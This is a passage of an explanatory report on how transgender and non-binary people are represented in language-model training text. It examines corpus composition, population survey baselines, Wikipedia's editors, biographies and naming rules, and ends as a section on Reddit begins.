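# Underrepresentation of Gender Minorities in the Text Used to Train Language Models

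## What does it mean to say that gender minorities are underrepresented in training text?

Gender minorities include transgender people, whose gender differs from the one they were assigned at birth, and non-binary people, whose gender is not exclusively man or woman. Cisgender people have the gender they were assigned at birth. The term "gender minorities" does not cover women as a group, although the best-known estimate of who writes training text is about women.

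A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires most of its command of language during pretraining. Developers gather a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model over billions of examples until it predicts the next token well from the ones before it. Everything the model learns about the word "non-binary" at this stage comes from how often people used it in the corpus, what they wrote around it and who they were.

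The claim that gender minorities are underrepresented in training text covers several different quantities, and nobody has figures for some of them.

### Where the text comes from

Developers have traditionally trained language models on web crawls, pages linked from Reddit, books and Wikipedia. The largest public crawl is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. OpenAI used Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, to choose pages for a dataset called WebText, which contains the pages that posts linked to, not the discussions themselves. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's vote score, to be included in the extended version, WebText2. OpenAI took this score as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful.

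The clearest published recipe is an old one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described how OpenAI mixed the training text of GPT-3:

| Source | Share of the 499 billion tokens available | Weight in training | Average passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
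| Books2 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. OpenAI deliberately set them out of proportion to the size of each source, sampling more often from the sources it considered better. Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training examples, and a Wikipedia sentence was used in training nearly eight times as often as a sentence from Common Crawl. "Share of the corpus" can mean either share of the stored text or share of the text used in training, counting repeats. Word for word, a gap on Wikipedia has more weight in training than the same gap on an obscure web page.

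Most leading developers no longer publish anything like this table. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Five indicators cover the training data's size, languages and subject domains, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could reproduce it. Companies earned 15% of those points on average, the lowest result for any topic in the index. Eight companies earned none, but IBM earned all five, so disclosure is evidently possible.

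The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary can be coarse. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks companies to pick one of three very broad size ranges and does not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources. The notice lists helping other firms assess the diversity of the data as a possible benefit of transparency, but the summaries published so far seem to contain too little information for that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, at least twenty times GPT-3's combined sources. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not disclose the weight given to each source or any information on who wrote the text.

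OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reviewed the summaries available in August 2026 and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's separate assessment of an earlier OpenAI summary, *GPT-5.5* (2026), lists the demographic characteristics of the data among the missing items. For current models, outsiders cannot do even the crude arithmetic that GPT-3's table allows.

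### Four measures

Authorship is the share of the text that gender minorities wrote. Subject matter is the share that is about them, whoever wrote it. Vocabulary is how often relevant words occur, such as "transgender", "non-binary", and neopronouns (newer third-person pronouns like xe or ze). Survival is the fraction of text by or about gender minorities that remains after developers filter the raw text, compared with the fraction of all text that remains. These filters rely on banned words, toxicity scores, or resemblance to a reference text.

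A text can represent gender minorities in its authorship, subject matter or vocabulary without doing so in all three. A database manual by a transgender engineer does so only in authorship. A newspaper column by a cisgender writer who wants transgender athletes out of women's sport does so in subject matter and vocabulary. A biography of a non-binary musician may use "they" throughout and contain none of the words a researcher searches for. "Non-binary" also appears regularly in engineering papers about error-correcting codes, where it doesn't refer to gender.

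The different meanings of underrepresentation also call for different evidence. Anyone with a copy of a corpus can count words in it. Finding text about gender minorities takes a search method and some checking by hand. Measuring how much of that text survives filtering requires the text from before and after the filter, which commercial developers rarely release. Identifying who wrote the text requires facts about people that the text itself seldom contains. Word counts are the easiest of these to produce, but they are weak evidence about authorship, since one prolific hostile website can push the count up.

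### The representation ratio

"Under" implies a comparison. The simplest one divides a group's share of the corpus by its share of the population:

representation ratio = share in the corpus ÷ share in the population

A group's representation in a corpus can be measured as its share of the words divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and a ratio below 1 means underrepresentation. For example, if gender minorities wrote 0.4% of the words in a corpus and made up 0.8% of the population, the ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, or half the proportional amount.

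Filtering changes the ratio only if it keeps a different fraction of the group's text than of other text. If a filter keeps 40% of all text but 30% of the text by gender minorities, their share falls from 0.4% to 0.4% × 30 ÷ 40 = 0.3%, and the ratio drops to about 0.38. If it kept 40% of both, it would remove most of what gender minorities wrote, but the ratio would stay at 0.5. A report that a filter removed a large amount of text about transgender people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much other text it removed.

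The ratio suits authorship, and it suits subject matter when the unit is a person, such as the share of biographies that are of transgender people. It does not suit vocabulary, because even if 0.8% of people are transgender, it does not follow that 0.8% of words or sentences should mention it. Most writing never states anyone's gender history, and "cisgender" is a rare word although nearly everyone is cisgender. Word frequencies should be judged by another standard, such as the frequency of comparable words or the number of examples a model needs.

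### How large is the population?

The ratio's denominator depends on surveys, and the choice of survey matters a great deal for a group this small. The most detailed recent US figures come from the Williams Institute, a research centre at the UCLA School of Law. *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (Herman and Flores, 2025) combines federal health surveys from 2021 to 2023 with statistical modelling to estimate that 2.8 million people aged 13 and over, or 1.0% of that age group, identify as transgender.

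That average conceals a steep slope by age:

| Age group | Share identifying as transgender |
|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 3.3% |
| 18 to 24 | 2.7% |
| 25 to 34 | 1.4% |
| 35 to 64 | 0.4% |
| 65 and over | 0.3% |

About 0.8% of all adults, or 2.1 million people, identify as transgender. Roughly a third of them are transgender women, a third transgender men and a third non-binary, so non-binary adults in this survey make up a little over 0.25% of the adult population. State estimates range from 0.4% in New Mexico to 1.2% in Minnesota. The institute's earlier adult estimates were 0.6% from 2014 data and 0.5% from 2017 to 2020, and the difference between the latest two estimates is not statistically significant. The youth figure was 1.4% in the previous edition, but Herman and Flores warn against inferring a trend because the data sources and methods changed.

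Estimates also vary because of how the questions are worded. The adult survey first asks, "Do you consider yourself to be transgender?" Only people who say yes hear the follow-up, which includes the option "gender nonconforming", the answer that Herman and Flores count as non-binary. Non-binary people who do not think of themselves as transgender answer no and are therefore not counted. High school students get a different question, which explains the term and then offers "not sure" and an option for not understanding the question, as well as yes and no. This difference could explain part of the gap between teenagers and adults, but hardly all of it, since the estimate for 18- to 24-year-olds, who answer the adult version, is still 2.7%.

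Official counts elsewhere are lower. Canada's 2021 census, which asked separately about sex at birth and gender, found that 0.33% of people aged 15 and over were transgender or non-binary. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether a person's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and 0.5% of those aged 16 and over said it was not. That question was voluntary and 6% left it blank, and the statistics office later cautioned that some respondents may have misunderstood it. One member of a household often fills in a census form for everyone, which probably lowers the count, so nationality probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

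The ratio for the imaginary corpus above, in which gender minorities wrote 0.4% of the words, depends on the comparison population. It is 0.5 against American adults and 0.15 against Americans aged 18 to 24, who may be a better match for the people who write on some websites. It is 1.2 against the Canadian census, which means gender minorities are overrepresented by that comparison. Better measurement of the text can't settle which population to use, so anyone who claims underrepresentation has to specify one, whether that is a country, the world's speakers of a language, or the people who write online.

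The American baseline may also get harder to update. According to the Williams Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026), federal data collections have lost more than 360 questions on sexual orientation and gender identity since January 2025.

### The 26.5% estimate, and why it does not transfer

The most explicit attempt to put a number on authorship is about women. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, a study from the University of Pittsburgh, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's training text. The authors had no access to that text. They took the published weights, found a stand-in for the gender of the writers in each source, and averaged:

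0.60 × 19% + 0.22 × 31% + 0.16 × 50% + 0.03 × 9% = 26.5%

The 19% figure for Common Crawl has the most weight in the calculation and the weakest evidence behind it. Kuntz and Silva started from a breakdown of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which other researchers had made by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. GPT-3's Common Crawl text came from 41 monthly snapshots and went through a different filter, so the calculation assumes that the two datasets are similar. Patents, Wikipedia and news sites were among C4's largest sources. Kuntz and Silva assigned patents 13%, the share of women among US patent owners, and Wikipedia 9%, the share of women among its editors in a survey from around 2010. They assigned news 37%, based on a 2010 survey of reporters in 59 countries. They then averaged the three percentages with equal weight, although patents supplied about five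 times as many tokens as Wikipedia.

These categories come from the 25 largest sites in C4, which make up roughly 1% of it. The paper acknowledges this and treats the 1% as representative because nothing better was available. This choice affects the total, which would have been about 37% if news alone had represented Common Crawl and about 20% if Wikipedia alone had.

The other inputs also have problems. The 31% for WebText2 is the share of Reddit users who were women in a 2016 Pew survey, but Reddit users linked to the pages rather than writing them. A man who links to a woman's essay adds a woman's text to the corpus. For books, the study uses 50%, the approximate share of recently published books written by women, even though OpenAI never said what Books1 and Books2 contain. Only the 9% for Wikipedia measures the source's own authors, and that figure was more than a decade old.

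Kuntz and Silva use their chain of guesses to argue for better disclosure, which would have made most of the guesses unnecessary. The guesses don't support the decimal place in 26.5%, but the conclusion that women wrote less than half of the text is fairly robust. With the other inputs held fixed, women would need to have written about 58% of the Common Crawl portion to bring the total to 50%.

The same calculation cannot be done for transgender and non-binary authors because the necessary data do not exist. The study's sources sort people into men and women, and the study acknowledges in a footnote that gender is not binary and that its datasets dictated this framing. A transgender woman who holds a patent would appear, at best, as a woman. A non-binary reporter would be recorded as a man or a woman, or left out.

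Guessing from names, a common substitute for asking writers their gender, fails for the same reason. A first name doesn't show whether someone is transgender. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reports that OpenAI used this method on its users, sorting their names into typically male, typically female and uncertain. The uncertain category is for ambiguous names, and most people called Alex or Robin are cisgender.

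Even a much better detector would be unreliable for a group this small. If 800 of 100,000 authors are transgender, a method that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would return 720 correct results and 992 false ones. The apparent share would be 1.7%, more than double the true 0.8%, and most of the people flagged would be cisgender. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter to an estimate of women's authorship, but it is larger than the entire transgender share in this example.

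A further difficulty, which research on women does not face, is that people often come out years after writing something, or never do. A blogger who wrote under one name in 2012 and transitioned in 2020 is a transgender author, but the 2012 text would not show it, and linking the old name to the new one could expose someone who wanted to keep them separate. The dependable way to learn whether authors belong to a gender minority is to ask them, as Wikipedia's editor surveys do, but hardly any other major source of training text does this.

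### What would a fair share be?

Even if the measurements existed, people would disagree about whether the target should be a proportional corpus, a sufficient one or an accurate one.

Proportionality is a clear rule, and it fits the idea that a system many people use should draw on the writing of all of them. But no developer has tried to build a corpus that way; OpenAI weighted GPT-3's training sources according to its view of their quality. Kuntz and Silva want developers to choose inputs that reflect the range of perspectives they hope to see in the outputs. That is not quite proportionality, since it could justify giving a small group more than its proportional share.

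A corpus is sufficient if it holds enough text for a model to learn from, which depends on absolute amounts. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a proportional share for 0.8% of the population would have been 2.4 billion. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same group would have written 8 billion even at a ratio of 0.1. It would be badly underrepresented, yet it would have supplied more than three times its proportional share of GPT-3's training text. Conversely, a strictly proportional corpus might contain too few examples of a particular neopronoun for a model to learn how the word is used in a sentence, because the people who use it are a small fraction of a small group.

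Accuracy concerns how the text describes gender minorities. A corpus could contain many news stories about transgender people, most of which misgender them (refer to them with words for a gender that is not theirs) or use their deadnames (the former names of people who have changed them). The group would be well represented by subject matter, but more such stories would make the corpus a worse guide to how transgender people describe themselves. Deleting the stories would lower the group's share of the corpus.

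Synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, widens the difference between the goals. OpenAI says it uses such text to fill out domains, languages and tasks where specialised data is scarce, but it does not mention gender. If a developer used synthetic data for neopronouns, the model might get all the examples it needed without gender minorities having written any of them.

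## Who writes Wikipedia, and how does it cover transgender and non-binary people?

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects, regularly surveys their volunteer editors and asks about their gender. The gender makeup of Wikipedia's editors matters more than the encyclopedia's size suggests, because OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training.

### What the editor surveys found

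About 1% of editors reported a non-binary gender in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), which drew on answers from 3,734 people. Of those who gave a gender, 90% were male and 8.8% female. The Foundation grouped editors by project and by how much they edited, and weighted the answers by the number of contributors in each project. It could not weight by demographic traits because no census of Wikipedia editors exists.

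One per cent of the 3,734 respondents is about 37 people. The Foundation states an overall margin of error of 2%, but that applies to shares near one half. For a share of 1% in a simple random sample of this size, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points either way, and weighting widens it somewhat. The figure for English Wikipedia alone is much less certain, because it supplied only 88 respondents. Of these, 1.7% gave a gender other than male or female, which is one or two people.

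Later surveys produced higher numbers. In a survey of contributors to Wikidata, the crowd-edited database of facts that supports Wikipedia, 25 of 872 respondents (2.9%) were non-binary (Wikidata, 2021). The organisers compared this with the Foundation's 2020 figure for all its projects, which was below 1.8%. Wiki Education, an American non-profit that brings Wikipedia editing into university courses, reports in *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* (2023) that 4% of respondents to the Foundation's next survey were "gender diverse". The Foundation uses this category for people who are neither only men nor only women.

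The newest published results come from a survey run in March and April 2024, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* page. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of respondents were men, 14% were women and 5% were gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. These figures add up to 103% because respondents could choose several answers.

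| Survey year | Men | Women | Non-binary or gender diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 90% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 2020 | 87% | 12% | under 1.8% |
| 2022 | 80% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 80% | 14% | 5% |

The fivefold increase in the last column over six years at least partly reflects changes in the survey. The category changed from "non-binary" to the broader "gender diverse", and a question that allows several answers will include people who would have picked "man" or "woman" if they had to choose one. Some of the rise may still be real, since many young people came out during those years. The column also doesn't count all gender minorities, since a transgender man who ticks only "man" is included in the 80%.

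The Wikimedia Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026. *Community Insights 2026*, the project's public task list, still shows the analysis as a future stage.

### Who answers a survey

Surveys of Wikipedia editors are voluntary, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A 2008 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation and a research institute of the United Nations University found that fewer than 13% of editors were women. It was open to anyone and covered readers as well as editors. In 2013, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw estimated how much voluntary participation had distorted that figure.

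Hill and Shaw used data on readers to correct for bias in the opt-in survey. In a representative Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 49.0% of Wikipedia users were women. Women were only 39.9% of American readers in the opt-in survey, so they had been less likely than men to take part. Hill and Shaw assumed that the same was true of editors. They modelled how likely people were to take part in the opt-in survey based on characteristics such as sex, marital status and whether they had children, then gave more weight to responses from underrepresented groups.

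A simplified version of the correction uses odds. The odds that a reader is a woman are 0.490 ÷ 0.510 = 0.96 in Pew's data and 0.399 ÷ 0.601 = 0.66 in the opt-in survey, so matching Pew's odds means multiplying the opt-in odds by about 1.45. Women were 17.8% of the American editors who responded, or odds of 0.217. Multiplying by that factor gives odds of 0.314, or a share of 24%. Hill and Shaw's full method, which also accounts for the other characteristics, gives 22.7%. For editors worldwide, their correction raises women's share from 12.7% to 16.1%, also assuming the bias is the same outside the United States.

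Repeating this for gender minorities would require a representative survey of Wikipedia readers that asks whether they are transgender or non-binary. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Editors who have had trouble over their gender might avoid a questionnaire from the Foundation, or might be more eager than most to be counted. A few joke answers can also noticeably inflate the count of a small group. If one man in a hundred ticked "gender diverse" for fun, that alone would add 0.8 percentage points to the group's share.

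If gender-diverse editors were twice as likely as others to respond to the 2024 survey, their true share would be about 2.6% instead of 5%. For their true share to be 0.8%, the share of American adults who identify as transgender, they would have to be six and a half times as likely to respond. A difference that large seems implausible, although joke answers and a broad category could explain part of the gap between 5% and 0.8%.

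Gender-diverse people are at least as common among Wikipedia editors as most population estimates would predict, and they may be several times more common. The 2018 figure of 1% already exceeded the Canadian census figure of 0.33%. It was below the 2.7% that Herman and Flores estimate for Americans aged 18 to 24, but the Wikimedia Foundation put the median contributor that year between 35 and 44, an age at which the American estimate is 0.4%. Wiki Education reports that 5% of its participants were gender diverse in 2024, the same share as among ordinary editors, although only about 3% would be transgender if they resembled American adults of student age. Most of these participants were editing because their instructors had assigned it, and 58% were women. The match suggests that this kind of question yields a figure around 5% in a young or online population, even if Wikipedia holds no special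 attraction for gender-diverse people.

### From editors to text

A headcount gives equal weight to someone who fixed five commas and someone who wrote a thousand articles. In 2009, women were 6% of the editors who had made more than 500 edits, and the average man had made twice as many edits as the average woman. If women were 13% of editors and made half as many edits as men on average, they would make 7% of the edits. Edit counts are also a rough measure of how much text someone contributes, since one edit may add a paragraph and another may delete it.

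The surveys have produced no such figure for gender-diverse editors. Their share of the text may be smaller than their share of editors. In 2018 the most active editors were older on average than the least active, while transgender and non-binary people are concentrated in the younger age groups. Much of the encyclopedia is also old, and a 2024 survey does not describe the editors who wrote a paragraph in 2007 that nobody has since rewritten. Still, a group that makes up 5% of editors would have written as little as 0.8% of the text only if its members wrote, on average, about 15% as much as other editors.

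Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper that Wikipedia volunteers produce, noted that a survey of both readers and contributors had found a more balanced gender ratio than the Foundation's surveys of contributors alone. The contributor surveys are the relevant ones for who writes Wikipedia, since readers don't write the text.

### How many biographies?

Gender minorities are easiest to count as subjects in Wikipedia's biographies. Wiki Education reports that women are now the subjects of 20% of biographies in English, up from less than 16% a decade earlier. Counts of transgender and non-binary subjects are harder to find, and they depend on how Wikidata describes people.

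Wikidata records sex and gender in a single field, "sex or gender", which editors can fill in with "female", "trans woman", "non-binary" or several other values. "Female" is a correct value for a transgender woman, but anyone who counts transgender people by searching for "trans woman" will miss her and, if they treat "female" as meaning cisgender, will put her in the wrong group. Adding "trans woman" to her entry would fix the count but label her as transgender in a public database. Editors may also enter "male" or "female" for a non-binary person, or leave an old value in place after the person has come out.

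Field, Park and colleagues (2021) made the best count of this kind as part of a larger study, *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*. They collected every English Wikipedia article on a living person in March 2020, apart from very short or unfinished ones. They took each subject's gender mainly from Wikidata. They also looked for Wikipedia categories with words such as "non-binary" or "genderqueer", because they had found that Wikidata gave a binary gender for some people in those categories. For 38,955 articles with neither a usable Wikidata entry nor any sign of a non-binary gender, they inferred gender from the most common pronouns. Among articles with entries, pronouns agreed with Wikidata 98.0% of the time.

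Of 444,045 biographies, 261 were of transgender women, 85 of transgender men and 200 of non-binary people, a total of 546, or 0.12%. Among American adults, 0.8% identify as transgender, which gives a representation ratio of 0.15. Among Americans aged 35 to 64, who may be a fairer comparison for people established enough to have a biography, the share is 0.4% and the ratio is about 0.3. Neither group is an ideal baseline for an encyclopedia that covers the whole world.

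The count is certainly too low. The method classified everyone with a plain "male" or "female" entry as cisgender unless a category indicated otherwise. The count also dates from March 2020, so the actor Elliot Page, who came out that December, would have been counted among the women. But reaching 0.4% would take 1,776 biographies, so to account for the whole gap, the method would have to have missed more than two-thirds of the transgender and non-binary people already in the encyclopedia.

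Wikipedia also covers transgender women, transgender men and non-binary people unequally. Herman and Flores found roughly equal numbers of the three groups among American adults who identify as transgender, but Wikipedia had three times as many biographies of transgender women as of transgender men.

### What the biographies look like

A simple comparison of averages would be a misleading way to study how editors write about the people they cover. If transgender people on Wikipedia are more often actors and less often footballers than men in general, their articles will differ because of their occupations. Field and colleagues therefore looked for a close counterpart to each person.

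The researchers used the categories that editors attach to every article, such as "American short story writers" or "Living people". The method compares the categories of, say, a non-binary novelist with those of every cisgender man in the collection and picks the man whose categories are most similar. Sharing a rare category counts for more than sharing a widespread one, since two short story writers have more in common than two living people. For the comparison with transgender and non-binary people, the researchers left out men whose categories included "LGBT".

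The number of categories on an article causes a difficulty. A simple count of shared categories favours men with long lists, who share more categories with everybody. Dividing by the length of the list overcorrects and favours men with short ones. Field and colleagues settled on a divisor that grows slowly:

0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × number of categories

Here 9.3 is the average number of categories per article, and the researchers chose the weight of 0.3 by trying values on a separate set of articles. The divisor is 15.5 instead of 30 for an article with 30 categories, and 8.0 instead of 5 for one with five. The researchers tested the method on random groups of articles, and this version did best overall. In these tests, a good method should find a counterpart group with no systematic differences. The researchers excluded any pair with fewer than two categories in common.

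| Group | Biographies found | Pairs compared | Average words: group / matched men | Average language editions: group / matched men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender women | 261 | 134 | 1,115 / 837 | 8.3 / 5.5 |
| Transgender men | 85 | 53 | 653 / 871 | 3.9 / 5.8 |
| Non-binary people | 200 | 127 | 1,087 / 915 | 7.8 / 5.9 |
| Cisgender women | 108,915 | 64,828 | 669 / 792 | 5.4 / 6.1 |

Field and colleagues found that biographies of cisgender women were shorter than those of their matches, as the usual claim would predict for every group. But biographies of transgender women were a third longer than those of their matches, and biographies of non-binary people were nearly a fifth longer. Neither of these two differences is statistically significant, which Field and colleagues attribute to the small size of the groups. Articles about both groups were available in significantly more languages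 than those about their matches.

Transgender men are the exception, with articles that were a quarter shorter than those of their matches and existed in about two fewer languages. With 53 pairs, a few unusually long or short articles could produce gaps like these, so the result should be checked with more data. It is consistent with the count of biographies, in which transgender men were the smallest group.

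Longer articles partly make up for the small number of people. The 546 biographies were 0.12% of those in the collection but held roughly 0.2% of the words, if the biographies that dropped out during matching were about as long as those that stayed. That may not be true, since the comparison covers only those that stayed, and almost half of the transgender women dropped out because no man was similar enough to match with them.

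More text does not always mean better treatment. Biographies of non-binary people devoted 8.5% of their length to a "Personal Life" section, compared with 2.7% for their matches. For transgender women, the figures were 7.3% and 1.9%. Field and colleagues read some of these articles and found that the sections often focused on gender identity. They suggest this may be a form of "othering", in which writers present people as departures from a norm. A more innocent explanation is that these biographers have a transition to describe, which readers might well expect to find. The matching can't separate these explanations, because cisgender men have no transition for editors to include or omit.

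The editing history is similarly ambiguous. Articles about non-binary people were on average about two years newer than their matches, yet had roughly twice as many edits (374 against 189). Some of those edits will be careful work, and some will be people changing pronouns back and forth.

### How the sourcing rules pass on gaps in the press

Three of Wikipedia's rules make its contents depend on what others have already published. The notability rule generally requires that several reliable, independent sources have covered a person in some depth before that person gets an article. The rule on reliable sources favours citing newspapers, academic work and books from established publishers over blogs and newsletters. The ban on original research keeps editors from adding what they know first-hand or have learned by interviewing someone.

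A non-binary composer's work may have been performed for twenty years but written about mainly in small community magazines. An editor who wants to write the composer's article needs sources that other editors will accept as reliable, and may find only one local newspaper profile, which is too little to show notability. The editor can't make up for this with an interview, because that would be original research, or with the composer's own website, because it isn't independent. If the editor publishes the article anyway, others may nominate it for deletion. If the article survives because a second newspaper runs a profile, but both profiles are mostly about the composer's gender, the article will be too, since the editor has nothing else to cite.

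A threshold for inclusion can also magnify a gap in press coverage. Suppose a person needs two substantial press articles to be eligible, and newspapers publish an average of 0.2 such articles per accomplished cisgender person and 0.1 per equally accomplished transgender person. If the articles appear independently, about 1.8% of the first group would have two or more, compared with 0.5% of the second. The second group gets half as much coverage per person, but its share of eligible people is only about a quarter as large. In practice, one profile tends to lead to another, which weakens the effect.

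Press coverage can also make an article about a transgender person easier to justify. A transgender politician or athlete may get more coverage, because they are transgender, than a cisgender colleague with the same career. The long, widely translated biographies of transgender women would fit this explanation. They would fit equally well with another possibility that Field and colleagues raise, which is that transgender women face a higher bar for inclusion and only the most prominent get articles.

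The direct evidence on how Wikipedia's rules affect coverage concerns women. In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) found differences between men's and women's biographies, which they attributed partly to the offline world and partly to how Wikipedia produces content. They suggested that Wikipedia consider revising its guidelines to allow for the difficulty of finding sources on women. Francesca Tripodi (2021) reported that 41% of the biographies editors nominated for deletion in April 2017 were about women, although only 17% of Wikipedia's biographies were. It is reasonable to expect similar mechanisms to affect transgender and non-binary people, about whom even less has been published, but these studies classified people only as men or women and did not test this.

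### Names and pronouns

The wording of existing articles is covered by a separate guideline. Wikipedia's gender identity essay, an explanatory page written by volunteers, reproduces the English edition's current version and gives a timeline of the arguments behind it. Under it, editors should use the name and gendered words that match a person's most recent statement of their gender, as reported in the latest reliable sources, even if most sources use something else. This applies to every phase of the person's life unless the person prefers otherwise, so an article would use "she" when describing a transgender woman's childhood.

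Wikipedia's rules on deadnames are stricter. If a living transgender or non-binary person was not yet notable under a former name, editors should leave that name out of the encyclopedia, even if reliable sources have printed it. If the person was notable under it, the name belongs in the opening sentence of the biography, after "born" or "formerly". Articles about films or competitions from before a transition normally use the current name first and may give the old one in brackets or a footnote. Editors should paraphrase quotations that contain the wrong name or pronoun but leave titles and author names in citations unchanged, so the old names remain in the references.

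Under Wikipedia's guideline on neopronouns, editors use "they" for people who go by it. They should generally also use "they" for people who go only by ze and hir, and mention the neopronouns once in the biography. A large majority of the editors who took part in an October 2022 discussion supported this. As a result, Wikipedia, which developers have weighted heavily in training data, contains statements that certain people use "ze" but hardly any sentences that refer to someone as "ze". A model can learn from such text that "ze" is a pronoun, but the text has few examples of where the word goes in a sentence or of its other forms.

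For binary transgender people, by contrast, Wikipedia's text is likely to be more consistent about names and pronouns than the newspapers it cites, because the guideline overrides the sources' usage. This is an inference from the rules, which vandals and careless editors often break. It also applies only to the English edition. Each language edition sets its own rules, and some have been openly hostile. Critics accused the Croatian Wikipedia of spreading homophobic propaganda, and at one time the only active administrator of the Amharic edition enforced Ethiopia's anti-LGBTQ laws there.

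### The disputes that produced the rules

According to the essay's timeline, an editor added Wikipedia's first guidance on gender identity in January 2006 without any discussion. A provision added in October 2007 applied a person's latest preference to their whole life. In 2012, opponents tried unsuccessfully to rank the rule below Wikipedia's general principle of using the most common name and, separately, to replace self-identification with whatever most reliable sources said.

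In August 2013, Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had leaked military documents to WikiLeaks, announced that she was a woman. Editors renamed her article at once. Others objected, and the article went back to her former name. Administrators locked it under that name for thirty days. Editors reached no consensus for the new name in a first formal discussion, but they reached a clear one in a second discussion in October. The Signpost (2015) counted 226 editors and more than 2,000 edits in the vote.

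The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that settles conduct disputes, then barred several editors from working on transgender topics. Some had insisted on calling Manning a man. Another had accused colleagues of transphobia, and the committee judged that this editor had treated the discussion as a battleground. Eruditorum Press' *Wikipedia Goes All-In on Transphobia*, a polemic from the time, called the outcome disastrous.

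Editors also narrowed the rule and later widened it again. When Caitlyn Jenner came out in 2015, they had to decide what to call her in the article on the 1976 Olympics, where she had won the men's decathlon. They chose to refer to her as male, and that October they firmly limited the guideline to a person's own biography. In August 2020, they extended the ban on non-notable deadnames from the first sentence of a biography to all articles. A widely attended discussion in February 2021 reversed the 2015 limit.

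Editors' decisions about transgender people's names and pronouns have varied. In 2023 they agreed to include Isla Bryson's former name in the article on the criminal case against her, but not in its introduction, even though she is a living transgender woman who was not notable under that name. A March 2024 proposal to set explicit conditions for naming dead transgender people failed. Editors could not agree on a pronoun for some historical figures, including the surgeon James Barry, so the articles avoid using pronouns for them.

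### Two complaints about the result

Two opposing groups of critics say Wikipedia covers the subject badly. One group says that coverage is poor and that transgender editors suffer for improving it. Vandals have repeatedly changed names and pronouns in transgender people's biographies. A harasser publicly deadnamed a transgender editor, and the Wikimedia Foundation has expressed concern that such abuse drives transgender editors away. In October 2022, forty French public figures, including the director Céline Sciamma and the philosopher Paul B. Preciado, joined a transgender association in signing an open letter that accused Wikipedia of misgendering and deadnaming transgender people, using photographs from before their transitions, and harassing openly transgender editors.

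The number of biographies supports the claim that Wikipedia underrepresents transgender and non-binary people, if coverage means how many people have articles. Article lengths in the matched comparison don't support it, except perhaps for transgender men. The reports establish that harassment happens, but not how much writing it has prevented. A gender-diverse share of 5% among editors is hard to reconcile with widespread departures, although a survey can't reach the editors who left.

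The other complaint is that the rules and articles take one side of a political dispute. The naming guideline partly supports this complaint, because Wikipedia ordinarily follows its sources but editors have made an express exception in favour of self-identification. Under the wording that The Signpost recorded in June 2015, editors were to favour self-identification even when reliable sources did otherwise. Someone who believes that sex determines whether a person is a man or a woman will find that Wikipedia's choice of pronouns goes against that belief. Defenders can reply that any choice of pronoun takes a side, and that a living person's privacy is a good reason to leave out a name they were not known by.

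Critics have made more serious charges against the articles on medicine. *Trans Wikipedia*, by the LGB Courage Coalition, a campaign group critical of youth gender medicine, describes one dispute in which editors argued for three months over whether to include a development at all. They reached a compromise, which an editor whom the group calls an activist promptly rewrote without consulting anyone. That editor received a warning. The group considers the warning far too mild, but that editor's opponents had won the argument over inclusion, and the administrators sided against the rewrite. The Signpost (2026) reports a broader attack from June 2026, in which the *New York Post* editorial board said that extremists present their own positions as scientific fact on subjects including gender.

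Neither an account of one dispute nor an editorial can establish which side usually prevails. To test the charge, people who don't know which editor wrote what would have to compare a sample of disputed passages with the medical literature. The editors disagree about who is distorting the articles. In June 2025, one of them requested a case titled "Transgender health care misinformation on Wikipedia" on Wikipedia's arbitration requests page (2025).

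Wikipedia has responded with special procedural rules for gender-related disputes and the people involved in them, set out in *Contentious topics/Gender and sexuality*. Any administrator who has no part in a dispute can impose a standard set of restrictions for up to a year. This makes a transgender person's biography a riskier place for a newcomer to start editing than an article on an uncontentious subject.

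## Who writes on Reddit, and what do voting and moderation keep?

The Wikimedia Foundation asks Wikipedia's editors about their gender, but nobody publishes a comparable survey of the people who write on Reddit. The best available evidence comes from general polls of American adults. These count everyone who uses the site, including those who only read it, and report results only for men and women.

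### How Reddit enters training data

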